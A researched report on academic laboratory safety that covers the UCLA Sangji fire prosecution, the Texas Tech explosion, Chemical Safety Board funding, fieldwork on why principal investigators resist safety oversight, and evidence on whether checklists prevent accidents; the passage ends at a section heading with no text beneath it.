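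The district attorney's office took two years to decide whether to bring charges. On 27 December 2011 it charged Harran and the university's governing board, the regents, with wilfully violating safety standards and so causing an employee's death. It did not pursue manslaughter charges. The regents faced three felony counts. Harran eventually faced four, which carried up to four and a half years in prison. The Daily Bruin (2011) reported that UCLA called the charges "outrageous".

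The regents settled in July 2012. They accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory and agreed to run a safety programme across the university's campuses and endow a $500,000 scholarship at the Berkeley law school, which had offered Sangji a place (Los Angeles Times' *UC regents strike plea deal in UCLA chemistry lab death*). The programme covered chemistry and biochemistry departments for four or five years (accounts differ). According to a news report reprinted by Metroforensics (2018), most of the programme required the university to follow the labour code it was accused of breaking.

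Harran's lawyers tried to discredit the state's investigator with an allegation about the investigator's youth, which the investigator called a case of mistaken identity. In August 2013 a judge found enough evidence for a trial. The lawyers then asked an appeal court to dismiss the case, arguing that UCLA, not Harran, had employed Sangji. A ruling might have settled whether a PI in California has an employer's legal duties towards the people in the group, but the case ended without an answer. The blogger Chemjobber regretted this in *Professor Patrick Harran and LADA reach agreement* (2014).

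In June 2014 Harran signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the charges would be dropped after up to five years if he met its conditions. He had to pay $10,000 to the burn centre that treated Sangji, do 800 hours of community service in UCLA's hospitals, teach a summer chemistry course for school leavers from poor districts and talk to new students about laboratory safety. He did not plead guilty and continued to run his laboratory, but for the purposes of the agreement he accepted responsibility for the conditions there on the day of the fire and promised not to deny it in public. In court he acknowledged that he was "ultimately responsible for the safety of personnel" (AP's *Settlement in case of UCLA chemist in fatal fire*).

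A judge dismissed the charges on 6 September 2018, nine months early, after Harran's lawyer said his client had met all the conditions. The district attorney's office objected but would not explain why, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. Sangji's family had planned to speak at the final hearing and learned of the dismissal five days later. By then the University of California had spent about 140 times the original fine on private law firms for itself and Harran, nearly $4.5 million according to Grant's *UC Spent Millions on Lab Death Case*.

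### Was it right to prosecute a lead scientist?

Sangji's family wanted a trial. They had decided not to sue for damages, saying they wanted justice, not money. They called the 2014 agreement "barely a slap on the wrist", and Sangji's sister Naveen asked how Harran could be allowed to go on supervising students. The judge doubled Harran's hours of community service at the family's request. The deputy district attorney said he understood their position but thought the agreement was fair in the circumstances.

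Some chemists agreed with the family. Paul Bracher of Saint Louis University said that a professor who had shown "such profound incompetence" at keeping a laboratory safe should not still be in charge of one (Chemistry World's *Out-of-court agreement resolves ongoing lab safety case*). He thought $10,000 meant little to someone earning $300,000 a year. He also expected the deal to make laboratories slightly less safe, because professors would conclude that the government wasn't serious about enforcing labour law in universities.

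Harran's lawyer, Thomas O'Brien, said the fire was "an accident, not a crime". The defence argued that Sangji was an experienced chemist who had botched a reaction she had done before, that nobody could be sure a lab coat would have saved her, and that a felony case would ruin the career of a scientist who depended on government grants. The evidence about Sangji's training, much of it from Harran's own group, weighs against the first argument. The argument about the lab coat is stronger, since investigators could not settle how much an ordinary cotton coat would have helped.

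Other people defended Harran because he had supervised his group much as other professors did. Wayne Wood, who managed safety at McGill University in Montreal, said that what happened at UCLA was unacceptable but could have happened to other professors too (Allen (2014), in *A young lab worker, a professor and a deadly accident*). A former PI, commenting on Chemjobber's post, argued that the university should bear the final responsibility because it can employ specialists and no single scientist can be an expert in every hazard and regulation. In the commenter's view, a PI deserves blame only for defying the safety office or for not telling it what the laboratory is doing.

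Even by that standard, Harran's position was weak. The safety office had warned him about the missing lab coats before the fire, but it had also agreed to let the follow-up wait, which supports the argument that the university failed as well. If most professors behaved as Harran did, it seems unfair that only the one whose employee died faced prison. But a habit that nearly everybody shares is unlikely to change unless someone outside the profession forces it to. Chemjobber thought that putting legal responsibility on PIs would improve safety but also have "a raft of negative unintended consequences".

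People who work in laboratory safety thought the case had a large effect. Russ Phifer, who ran a national register of certified chemists, said it had done more for laboratory safety than anything else in 20 years. Wood said his managers used to hesitate when he wanted to penalise a laboratory and now backed him. Neither man could separate the effect of the charges from the effect of the death, and Wood dated the change from the death. UCLA had bought the coats, increased its inspections and opened a safety centre before prosecutors charged anyone, but the state was already investigating, so the threat of charges may have sped up these changes.

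### New rules, guidance and inspections

UCLA changed more than any other university. In 2009 it set up a committee to review its laboratory procedures and gave laboratories less time to correct serious violations (Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab study stresses safety*). It tightened its policy on protective equipment and began making many more inspections, often unannounced. Each laboratory now had to fill in a hazard assessment and revise it every year, or sooner if conditions changed. In early 2011 the university opened the Center for Laboratory Safety to study which safety practices work.

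The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Chemistry Lab Explosion* (October 2011) made recommendations to three organisations. The board asked OSHA to tell laboratories plainly that they must control physical hazards such as explosions as well as the health hazards its standard covers, but did not ask it to change the standard. It asked the American Chemical Society, the chemists' professional body, for guidance on assessing hazards in research laboratories. It asked Texas Tech to extend its chemical hygiene plan to physical hazards, check that people followed it, and set up a system for reporting accidents and near misses, with one authority responsible for making sure someone acted on the reports.

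The board cannot enforce its recommendations, but it tracks the responses to them. In May 2012 it changed the status of Texas Tech's case to "Open – Acceptable Response", according to Texas Tech University's *The U.S. CSB Investigation*. This status meant that the university had proposed something that would satisfy the recommendation but had not finished doing it. The board's status labels show whether an organisation has done what the board asked, but they don't measure whether its students are less likely to be injured.

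The American Chemical Society had already formed a task force on safety culture after the Texas Tech explosion, and in 2012 it published *Creating Safety Cultures in Academic Institutions*. In 2015 it responded to the board with a longer guide, *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories*, which explains several ways to work out what could go wrong in an experiment. One is to ask "what if?" at each step. A student at Texas Tech might have stopped after asking what would happen if ten grams of the compound behaved differently from a tenth of a gram.

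The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published the most ambitious proposals in *Safe Science* (2014). *Safe Science* recommended that presidents and provosts treat safety as a core value of the university and count a professor's record of fostering it in decisions about promotion, tenure and pay. It also recommended that researchers write a hazard analysis in their notebooks before starting an experiment, and it called for a national system for reporting accidents and near misses anonymously, without fear of punishment. The proposal on tenure probably had the most force, because professors usually care more about tenure and promotion than about a failed inspection. But all of the recommendations were advice that universities were free to ignore.

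Funders and journals have some power that an advisory committee lacks, since scientists need grants and publications. The Department of Homeland Security, which had paid for the explosives work at Texas Tech, began requiring independent safety audits of laboratories before it released a grant. This closed the gap in oversight that the board had found in the Texas Tech contracts. Since 2017, the American Chemical Society's journals have required authors to point out unexpected, new or significant hazards in the work they report. These warnings can help other groups that later try the same reaction, but they come too late to protect the students who did the original work.

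Some departments acted without waiting for a rule. Bill Tolman, who chaired chemistry at the University of Minnesota, saw a video about Sangji's death and, with help from the chemical company Dow, set up a student-run safety board alongside the university's professional one. He told Allen that the students were changing the culture, but he gave no accident figures.

### Did laboratories become safer?

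UCLA told Allen that by late 2013, 95 per cent of people were complying with its policy on protective equipment. Its safety staff had previously regarded working without a lab coat as normal. The university credited a steep increase in unannounced inspections, which are harder to prepare for than the announced one Harran's laboratory had failed.

People who worked there were less impressed. Judy Sweeney, a long-serving administrative assistant in the chemistry department, said she still saw people working in laboratories on Saturdays in shorts and flip-flops. Inspectors may well see less weekend work, so her account and the 95 per cent figure could both be right. Rita Kern, a staff researcher who sat on the safety committee formed after the fire, thought safety had improved but that "the message hasn't gotten through". A postdoc in chemical engineering told the Center for Public Integrity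 that the university had tightened up, but that much of the change was paperwork.

State inspections soon after the fire support the sceptics. Cal/OSHA visited in August 2009 and February 2010 and cited UCLA for 16 violations, six of them in its serious categories. UCLA paid $36,690. Kevin Reed, the vice chancellor for legal affairs, suggested while contesting a round of fines that the regulator had ignored the university's improvements or had given in to outside pressure, possibly connected with union negotiations (LAist). The citations show that the first round of reforms had not reached every laboratory, but we can't tell from them whether conditions were getting worse, because more inspections usually turn up more violations.

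Lab coat use is also an incomplete measure of safety. Coats make burns less severe, but one would not have kept the plunger in Sangji's syringe and would have done very little to protect the student at Texas Tech. To know whether research became safer, we need to compare the number of injuries with the number of people working in laboratories.

The closest thing to national data is a 2012 survey by Nature and UCLA's safety centre, which Richard Van Noorden described in Nature in January 2013. Of about 2,400 scientists who answered, some 86 per cent thought their laboratory was a safe place to work, yet nearly half had been injured, by anything from an animal bite to inhaling a chemical. Thirty per cent had seen an injury serious enough to need medical attention. Many said that they often worked alone and that some injuries went unreported. People chose whether to take part, and those who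 had been hurt may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for all scientists. It is harder to explain in this way why many people who had been injured still thought their laboratory was safe. There was no similar survey before 2008, so the results also cannot show a trend.

Nearly eleven years after Sangji's death, Ménard and Trant published *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Nature Chemistry, 2020), which examined the research on how often accidents happen, what contributes to them and whether training works. They found the field underdeveloped, and noted that people had called for reflection after each serious accident but nobody had gathered the data that would show whether attitudes and behaviour had changed.

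Better reporting could make the record look worse. The Chemical Safety Board counted 120 university incidents between 2001 and 2011, but these were only the ones it had heard about. It estimated that more than 110,000 graduate students and postdocs were at risk, which would give about one incident per 10,000 people a year. If universities followed the board's advice and reported every near miss, the count would multiply even if every laboratory had become safer. The select agent reports, which tripled while infections stayed rare, present the same problem.

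Counting only deaths avoids most of the reporting problem, because universities can hardly overlook a death, but deaths are too rare to show whether safety has improved. If fatal chemistry accidents at American universities happened on average once every four years, there would be a 37 per cent chance of a four-year period without one, even with no change in safety. A university could carry out every recommendation in *Safe Science*, see no deaths for a decade and still not know whether the recommendations had helped or it had just been lucky.

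Individual accidents can show that a lesson did not reach a particular laboratory. The 2016 explosion in Hawaii came a day after a near miss with a smaller tank, and more than four years after the board had urged universities to learn from such events. Overall, the evidence suggests that protective clothing, inspections and formal training improved at UCLA and some other universities, but that nobody knows whether fewer people are hurt.

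### What has become of the Chemical Safety Board

The board that investigated Texas Tech has fewer than 50 staff and a budget of about $14 million, and it has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, mostly to industry. The White House has repeatedly proposed closing it, on the grounds that it duplicates work by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, disagrees, because regulators mostly check whether a company broke a rule, while the board can look at causes that no rule covers (WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026)). Texas Tech supports his view, because an inspector looking only for breaches of OSHA's laboratory standard could have missed the main problem there.

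The administration's fiscal year 2026 budget asked Congress to end the Chemical Safety Board's funding. Congress refused, and in January 2026 the Senate voted 82 to 15 for a package that gave the board $14 million through the end of September (Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). The administration again requested no funding for 2027. On 26 May 2026, a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The board began to investigate, but OPB (2026) pointed out that its money might run out before it finished.

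A House committee first considered cutting the board's budget to about $8.2 million (Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*). It then approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), but the bill still had to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. In late November Congress had not finished the 2027 budget, and a stopgap law was funding the government at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December (Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026)). A member of Congress from the Longview area said in May that three of the board's seats were vacant.

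## Why do principal investigators resist safety oversight?

Whether the reforms that followed the accidents at UCLA and Texas Tech changed how people worked in the lab depended largely on the principal investigator (PI), as UCLA's safety staff had already found with lab coats. "Resist" is a slightly misleading word for what many PIs do. Researchers who have spent months or years observing laboratories describe some defiance, but more often PIs who pay little attention to safety rules or delegate them, and groups that follow only the rules that suit their work.

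### Who is responsible, and who can stop the work

The PI, who controls the group's money and its members' prospects, is also formally responsible for safety. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, describe how an American university they call Eastern University put this responsibility in writing. In 1999, inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recorded more than 3,000 violations there, all but one of them minor. Their main complaint was that nobody could show them who was responsible for what. Eastern settled by agreeing to create a management system with written duties, training, inspections and a database to let the university monitor itself.

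Legal responsibility under the new system lay entirely with the academics, from the PI up to the head of department and the dean. The safety office had more than fifty staff, but their role was to advise and help. The university's lawyer told the committee designing the system not to confuse this support network with "those who have real responsibility", meaning the PIs.

A safety representative in each laboratory, usually a student, postdoc or technician, did much of the day-to-day checking and inspected the laboratory every week. If the representative found a problem and the PI wasn't interested, the representative was to go to a safety coordinator employed by the department, then the head of department, then the department's safety committee. One member of the design group described these steps to his colleagues and imagined the PI answering "don't bother me" at each one. Huising and Silbey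 thought he was being ironic about the last step, because the committee was made up of professors who didn't want to be bothered either.

Texas Tech's safety office had no power to close a laboratory. Eastern's rules allowed the university to suspend a laboratory's work, cut off its funds or close it, but only in very serious cases. The head of radiation protection could remember only three incidents in more than 25 years that had reached the university-wide committee. In one, a scientist had broken the rules on purpose and admitted it in an email, and the university's president recommended dismissal.

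For a minor incident, the first response was a conversation and perhaps an oral warning, with no written record. One member of the group objected that five people could each warn the same researcher about the same problem without anyone noticing the repetition. People from the laboratories wanted no record because they feared small lapses would add up to a serious case and interrupt their research.

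The PI often doesn't see what happens at the bench, as in Bedson's smallpox laboratory and Harran's group. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) describes "Med Laboratory", a biomedical laboratory of 41 people where one senior scientist handled everyday supervision, including safety, on the PI's behalf. This may work well if the senior scientist is good at it, but the PI, who has the authority, then knows about the hazards mostly at second hand.

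Huising and Silbey compare professors with executives, doctors and employees valued by important clients or funders, because an organisation that depends on such people finds it hard to make them follow its rules. The same may be true of research teams at AI companies.

### How safety staff won cooperation at Eastern

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011), an earlier article also set at Eastern, examined how the new coordinators did their jobs. It drew on six years of fieldwork, in which a team of observers attended meetings, worked in laboratories, interviewed people and collected documents. Huising and Silbey followed more than 30 questions about the rules from when someone asked them until someone settled on an answer.

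The coordinators had laboratory experience but little specialist training. They had to check whether chemicals were stored "appropriately when not in use", but their inspection checklist did not define "appropriately" or "when not in use". The safety office's specialists gave them little help, having seen other management schemes come and go and doubting that the coordinators could ever do a specialist's job. One coordinator said the worst thing to do was walk into a laboratory and admit to not being sure what the scientists needed to do.

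One question was what people could pour down the sink. The coordinators asked the specialists, the scientists, facilities staff, colleagues at other universities and, in one case, a coordinator's spouse. They found that some scientists were pouring chemicals into the small sinks inside their fume hoods because they believed equipment in the basement purified the waste. One old building had once had a treatment plant, and several built in the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid, but renovations had removed some of the tanks and disconnected others. Older scientists had taught the habit to younger ones, and research groups had taken it with them when they moved, so a practice that was legal in one building had spread to buildings with no treatment.

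The coordinators proposed a sticker above every sink listing 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain. A waste contractor would take everything else. The specialists objected that no single list could be right for every laboratory, and that this one would produce more waste than necessary. The coordinators thought people would follow a cautious rule but not a more accurate one, so the stickers went up across the university.

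Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. The coordinators did not expect practice to match the rules exactly, but they kept it close by getting to know the people, buildings and habits involved and negotiating changes that scientists could accept. According to the article, this was possible because outside inspectors were a credible threat, the coordinators had plenty of unscheduled time, and their managers mostly left them alone. In the seventh year the EPA declared Eastern compliant.

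This is good evidence that patient staff can get professors to cooperate, but much weaker evidence that laboratories became safer. Eastern had no recorded toxic spills or releases before the inspection, so it had no poor record to improve on. It also had money, committed leaders and a legal agreement with the EPA, which many universities lack. Even there, some coordinators never joined the group that worked this out, and several of those left within months. Huising and Silbey warn that other institutions can't count on such cooperation arising on its own.

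### How one laboratory chose which rules to follow

Evans and Silbey studied the same problem from inside a research group. One of them spent 17 months in Med Laboratory, usually two or three days a week, learning procedures as a newcomer would and following scientists through their experiments. She also did 33 interviews. The laboratory researched blood diseases and cancer using radioactive materials, toxic chemicals and an engineered virus that could infect people.

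Evans and Silbey identified 33 recurring safety practices and compared them with the written rules. The scientists they studied wanted to prevent injuries and pollution, as regulators did. They also wanted to protect their experiments from contamination and to be able to trust the people working next to them, two concerns that hardly appear in safety law.

| How the group treated the practice | Number of practices | Example |
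|---|---|---|
| Everyone had to comply | 15 | Recording each use of radioactive material |
| Experienced people used their judgement | 6 | Wearing a lab coat |
| The group relied on its own techniques | 9 | Opening and closing tubes quickly to limit toxic vapour |
| People complied mainly for inspections | 3 | Keeping the space below the ceiling clear |

The 15 practices in the first row all concerned hazards that threatened the scientists' bodies, the environment, the experiments and trust between colleagues at the same time. When a postdoc found a radioactive spill in an oven and no entry in the logbook, he emailed the whole laboratory and threatened to raise it at the next day's meeting. The person responsible came forward and had to repeat the radiation training. The radioactivity was low, and the senior scientist was more upset by the carelessness.

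Newcomers tended to wear lab coats all the time, while experienced scientists put them on only for work they considered especially dangerous, so people also took a coat as a warning to keep away. Colleagues teased those who always wore one and said that lab coats were "for when you are cold". A new doctoral student worried that if she kept asking for a coat and glasses, people would think of her only as the student with the coat and glasses.

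Evans and Silbey conclude that the scientists had taken over the regulations and used them to strengthen their control of the work. They also argue that this mixture of law and expertise produced a safety culture that was resilient and suited to the laboratory. Their observations support the first conclusion better than the second. They did not compare the laboratory's injuries with those of a stricter one, and a single group with an attentive senior scientist may not be typical. They also recorded some worrying habits. For example, the group did not hide its mouth pipettes from inspectors because it expected nobody to object, although the rules prohibited mouth pipetting, which had caused infections for decades.

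Other research suggests that Med Laboratory was not unusual in departing from the written rules. Bruns (2009), in *Leveraging functionality in safety routines*, spent six months in a molecular biology laboratory studying why standard safety routines vary so much in practice. But most of this detailed fieldwork comes from biology, and none of it measures how common each pattern is.

### Reasons for resisting

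Scientists get credit for publishing a result first, so delays matter. At Eastern, a city inspector emptied a building because its corridors were not clear enough, and the scientists begged the coordinators to find out what would satisfy him next time, because an unplanned interruption could destroy an experiment. Time pressure also played a part in CDC's bird flu mix-up in 2014. But the wish to avoid delays can also make people careful. Med Laboratory strictly followed its own rules for cleaning fume hoods because bacteria could ruin weeks of work, and several scientists said they weren't worried about the bacteria making them ill. Most of this evidence concerns people at the bench, though PIs often set their deadlines.

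There is less evidence about cost. Huising and Silbey observe that PIs who win more funding often hire more people than they have benches for, and the crowding is itself a hazard. Giving each person enough space would mean a smaller group or a larger laboratory. Safer equipment and extra training also take money and time, so cost probably plays some part. But neither the Eastern studies nor Evans and Silbey measured how much money or time research groups spent on compliance.

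Professional identity is a better documented reason for resistance. *Making sense of safety*, an interview study of academics who run active laboratories, found that these academics understood their institution's safety programme through the sense of what a scientist is that they had developed during their own education. At Med Laboratory, knowing when a lab coat was unnecessary showed that a person had become an expert.

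Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, found that this identity varied between disciplines. Chemists at Eastern mostly treated the new safety rules as part of doing chemistry, since chemists had for centuries designed laboratories to withstand fumes and fire. Biologists mostly saw the rules as one more institutional demand that they could delegate. They also had more people to delegate to, because biology groups usually employed permanent managers and technicians, while chemistry groups relied on students and postdocs who came and went. Silbey notes exceptions in both disciplines. The fires and explosions at UCLA and Texas Tech happened in chemistry departments, so a tradition of taking hazards seriously is not enough to prevent accidents.

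PIs may also suspect that the rules exist to protect the university from lawyers and regulators. The evidence for this motive is mostly indirect, but Eastern gave its scientists some reason for suspicion. Inspectors had found thousands of violations there, although the university had no record of toxic releases, and a lawyer led the effort to satisfy the inspectors. Before the final audit, safety staff chose people they regarded as "bad actors" for a practice run, partly to make it less likely that the real auditors would interview them.

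Before each inspection, Med Laboratory's senior scientist went round with a stick marked at 18 inches, the clearance that fire rules required below the ceiling, and removed anything stored too high. The boxes gradually came back afterwards. Still, he thought that inspections every three or six months would get people to clean up more often.

Finally, many scientists have a low opinion of safety staff, who rank below professors in a university and often know less about the experiment. Members of Med Laboratory usually cleaned up spills themselves, because calling the safety office might stop work and would show everyone that the person who spilled the chemical could not deal with it. Scientists also complained to CDC's outside experts that their safety office knew too little about laboratory work.

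The contempt can be mutual. At Eastern, PIs complained that they were responsible for broken eyewash stations and fume hood doors that only the facilities office, which was notoriously slow, could repair. To the PIs, it was the administrators who didn't want to be bothered. Huising and Silbey point out that most of the 31 problems inspectors found in Harran's laboratory in October 2008 involved things such as signs, waste labels, first aid supplies and crowding. The crowding arose because his permanent laboratory was not ready, but some of the other problems were easy to fix, and he needed no help from the facilities office to make people wear lab coats.

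### The case for leaving safety to the scientists

The strongest argument for autonomy is that scientists often know the most about the hazard. A research group may make a virus or a chemical that no safety sheet describes. Med Laboratory developed its own procedures for its engineered virus, in consultation with the safety office, because the procedures had to fit the experiments and the layout of the rooms. Silbey adds that legislators and regulators designed most environmental and workplace safety rules for mass production.

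General rules can also be a poor fit for a particular laboratory. The standard procedure for phenol, a toxic chemical, required people to keep its container tightly closed, which is impossible while transferring small amounts into dozens of tubes. Med Laboratory stored hazardous waste in its only chemical fume hood, which made the hood awkward and sometimes dangerous to use. A technician therefore added the pure phenol in the hood, moved the diluted samples to her bench and opened each tube for as short a time as possible. No written rule described this technique. Her trust in it was understandable, although an inspector might reasonably have asked why the laboratory didn't move the waste.

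Some instructions contradict each other. The senior scientist pointed out that people should wear gloves to carry cells but not in shared spaces such as the lift, which they had to use to reach one of the machines. He wondered whether to wear one glove and press the lift button with the other hand.

Some safety instructions warn about nearly everything. One new doctoral student said that chemicals always came with advice to wear goggles and gloves, and that most scientists would consider this excessive nine times out of ten. She could not tell which warnings to take seriously, so she usually wore the lab coat. If warnings were rarer and better targeted, experienced scientists might also pay more attention to them.

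The third argument is that an hour a PI spends on forms is an hour he or she can't spend showing a student how to handle a syringe. At Eastern, lawyers, safety staff, academic leaders and laboratory representatives spent hundreds of hours negotiating a document on the consequences of breaking the rules, and the document grew from about three pages to twelve. When a lawyer edited one version, the laboratory representatives were so offended that they stopped taking part for a long while. Many of her changes were only grammatical, but they believed she was overruling decisions they had made together. It is harder to find evidence on how many hours PIs themselves lose, or whether they would use those hours to supervise people more closely.

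### Who bears the risk?

Researchers can know a lot about a material without knowing how it can hurt people. Huising and Silbey found that Eastern's scientists understood the properties that mattered for their research but paid less attention to effects on health and the environment, and did not always know the rules. Skilled chemists and biologists there wrongly believed for years that the basement had a treatment plant, until the coordinators traced the pipes. Karen Wetterhahn was similarly mistaken about how well her gloves protected her.

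Scientists may also give too much weight to hazards that threaten their work. Evans and Silbey found that labs were more likely to treat a rule as optional when it protected only the person following it. They put lab coats in this category, and experienced lab members discouraged wearing them routinely. One postdoc reasonably complained about colleagues who put on extra layers for virus work and then carelessly carried tubes of virus to a shared centrifuge, where a leak could expose everybody. But a coat can matter a great deal to a wearer who catches fire, even if it does nothing for the experiment.

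Discretion also requires experience, and laboratories constantly take in people who lack it. During the 17 months of fieldwork, 15 of Med Laboratory's 41 members left and were replaced, and most technicians arrived straight from college. One technician forgot the method a postdoc had taught him for washing mouse embryos and poured bloody liquid into a bin meant for needles and broken glass. The senior scientist did tell newcomers working without coats to put one on. But other experienced members made fun of people who wore coats, and a new student may care more about fitting in with those members.

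Informal control by colleagues can't be relied on to solve these problems. Evans and Silbey cite earlier research showing that professionals are reluctant to deal with each other's offences and often have no means of making a colleague comply. *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects more broadly to the idea that science works best when outsiders keep away. It argues that basing rules on an idealised picture of research that leaves out the social side of science is dangerous. That social side includes students' need for references and PIs' need for results.

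The most serious objection to autonomy is that the PI usually isn't the one who gets hurt. Wetterhahn did the dangerous work herself, but Sangji and the student injured at Texas Tech were junior members of their groups, and Janet Parker didn't work for the smallpox laboratory. Harran kept his laboratory after he was prosecuted, but a junior researcher who refuses a dangerous task may lose the PI's support.

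A PI may well know better than an inspector how to transfer phenol or contain a new virus, and safety staff who ignore that knowledge will write bad rules. This expertise is a good reason to let PIs help decide how a laboratory controls a hazard, but a much weaker reason to let them decide alone how much risk a technician, a cleaner or the people downstairs should take.

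## Do checklists work in exploratory research?

A checklist is a short list of points that people confirm before or during a task. It helps most when people already know the right steps but occasionally forget one. For example, an experienced pilot distracted by a radio call can forget to lower the landing gear, and reading the checklist aloud catches the mistake.

For a checklist to work, the task has to be much the same each time, or the list will contain the wrong items. Its writers must already know the hazards, because they can only list what they think of. People also need a moment to stop and read it. Sterilising waste or changing a gas cylinder meets all three conditions. Making a compound for the first time usually meets only the last, since the chemist can stop before adding anything to the flask.

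### The evidence from hospitals

Surgery is a good place to test checklists because hospitals do the same operations many times and record deaths. WHO's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity. In the first large study of it, published in 2009, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist.

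From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and almost all of them introduced one at about that time. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted its checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After they adjusted for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days had fallen from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

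The checklists may still have had an effect, as the change in the odds of death could plausibly have been anything from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. If the fall in deaths was real, there were about 64 fewer deaths in the second period. But the study rules out an improvement as large as the one in 2009. There was also less room for improvement in Ontario, where three in five patients had operations that did not need a hospital stay.

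People disagree about why the gain was so small. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought this unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Staff can tick every box without talking to each other. Urbach suggested that requiring a checklist may work less well than letting hospitals develop their own, because people are more motivated when they choose to do something (HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*). However, hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late. Urbach and colleagues noted that the only other studies to match the 2009 results had combined the checklist with team training or a larger safety programme.

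The best-known success in intensive care also combined a checklist with other measures. In Michigan in the mid-2000s, Peter Pronovost and colleagues gave doctors five steps for inserting a catheter into a large vein, including washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular disinfectant. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Bloodstream infections from the catheters fell by as much as two-thirds, and the improvement lasted for the 18 months of the study. The hospitals had also appointed team leaders, trained staff and reported infection rates back to them, so the improvement can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

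These results suggest that checklists can help with repeated tasks, but much depends on whether people use them properly and whether someone can object when they don't. Checklists are less promising in university laboratories, where tasks change more often and the person best placed to notice a missed step may be a student who needs a reference from the PI.

### Rules for work that keeps changing

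Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules and found two views of them. In the first, experts write rules that limit what workers may do, and managers treat any departure as misconduct to suppress. In the second, skilled workers develop rules and adapt them to situations that the writers did not foresee, and knowing how to adapt them is part of being competent.

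The first view suits work whose hazards are well understood, such as disposing of needles, where improvising benefits nobody. The second view fits the Med Laboratory technician who worked out her own way of handling phenol. But it assumes that the person adapting the rule is an expert, and a new doctoral student may not know which part of a procedure matters.

Hale and Borys tried to combine the two views, and treated monitoring and changing rules as central to managing them. Similarly, *Attributes of a Strong Lab Safety Culture*, from Stanford's safety office, allows laboratory members to adapt safety procedures if the new version still meets the intent of the requirement. This only works if people understand the intent, so a procedure should explain why each important step is there. The chemicals in the *Brucella* protocol that CDC's anthrax team borrowed were suitable because *Brucella*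 forms no spores. If the protocol had explained this, the scientist might have realised that it would not work for anthrax.

Managers also need to hear when a rule does not fit. *From Survey to Action* (2026) describes a survey of 245 laboratory workers at a large American university. 85 per cent said their laboratories used standard operating procedures, but only 68 per cent said they documented near misses. Some wanted inspectors' checklists to leave out things laboratory staff could not control, such as faults in the building. The survey covers one university and relies on self-reports, but it suggests that laboratories find it easier to write procedures than to collect the information they need to improve them.

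In their 2016 book *Safer Healthcare*, the patient safety researchers Charles Vincent and René Amalberti argue that the right way to manage risk depends on how much uncertainty the work involves. They contrast three approaches. Airlines and nuclear plants avoid risk by standardising the work and refusing to operate in bad conditions. Firefighters accept some risk and manage it through teams trained to adapt. Deep-sea fishing crews and mountaineers take on risk as part of the job and rely heavily on individual skill. Vincent and Amalberti think hospitals contain all three kinds of work, so a single safety strategy would not suit a whole hospital.

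Research laboratories also need different approaches to safety for different tasks. Sterilising waste should be run like airline work, while a first synthesis is closer to firefighting. Laboratories should not copy mountaineers, who choose their own risks and are usually experienced, because the people at the bench are often trainees carrying out someone else's project. The firefighting comparison is imperfect too, because firefighters have commanders on the scene who can order them out, while many PIs are rarely at the bench.

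### Which accidents could a checklist have stopped?

In some of the laboratory accidents, a sound rule existed and people ignored it or never learned it. In others, the work was new and no rule covered it, or people followed a rule that turned out to be wrong.

| Accident | What was wrong | Could a checklist have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA fire, 2008 | The laboratory did not follow the manufacturer's sound instructions | Probably, if someone had enforced it |
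| CDC bird flu mix-up, 2014 | A scientist in a hurry cut short accepted practice | Possibly, if a colleague had to confirm each step |
| CDC anthrax, 2014 | No approved plan for using a borrowed method on a new organism | No, but a review of the plan might have |
| Texas Tech explosion, 2010 | No rule required approval for a larger batch | No, but a question about scale might have |
| Dartmouth poisoning, 1996 | The recommended gloves did not work | No |
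| Live anthrax from Dugway, 2015 | The procedure for killing and testing spores was inadequate | No |

Some of these accidents also had a second, different kind of cause. The Texas Tech students never learned of the limit, CDC's flu team had no approved procedure for that day's work, and some Dugway staff falsified records.

A checklist would have been most useful at UCLA, though it would have had little effect unless the group treated it as compulsory. The necessary steps were all known before the fire and would have fit on a card: bottle clamped, needle long enough, syringe less than half full, coat on. But the inspector's warning about the missing coats had changed nothing, and Ménard and Trant add that no university policy formally required protective equipment at the time.

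At Dartmouth, a checklist might even have been falsely reassuring, because Wetterhahn could truthfully have ticked "gloves on" and "working in the fume hood". A better question would have been "how do we know these gloves stop this liquid?", because in 1996 nobody knew whether they did.

Questions like that can go on a checklist too. Under the WHO surgical checklist, the surgeon tells the team about any critical or unexpected steps, which is useful even when the operation is unusual. A laboratory checklist could include the question "What is different from last time?" At Texas Tech, the answer would have been that there was about a hundred times as much explosive.

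### Industrial laboratories explore too

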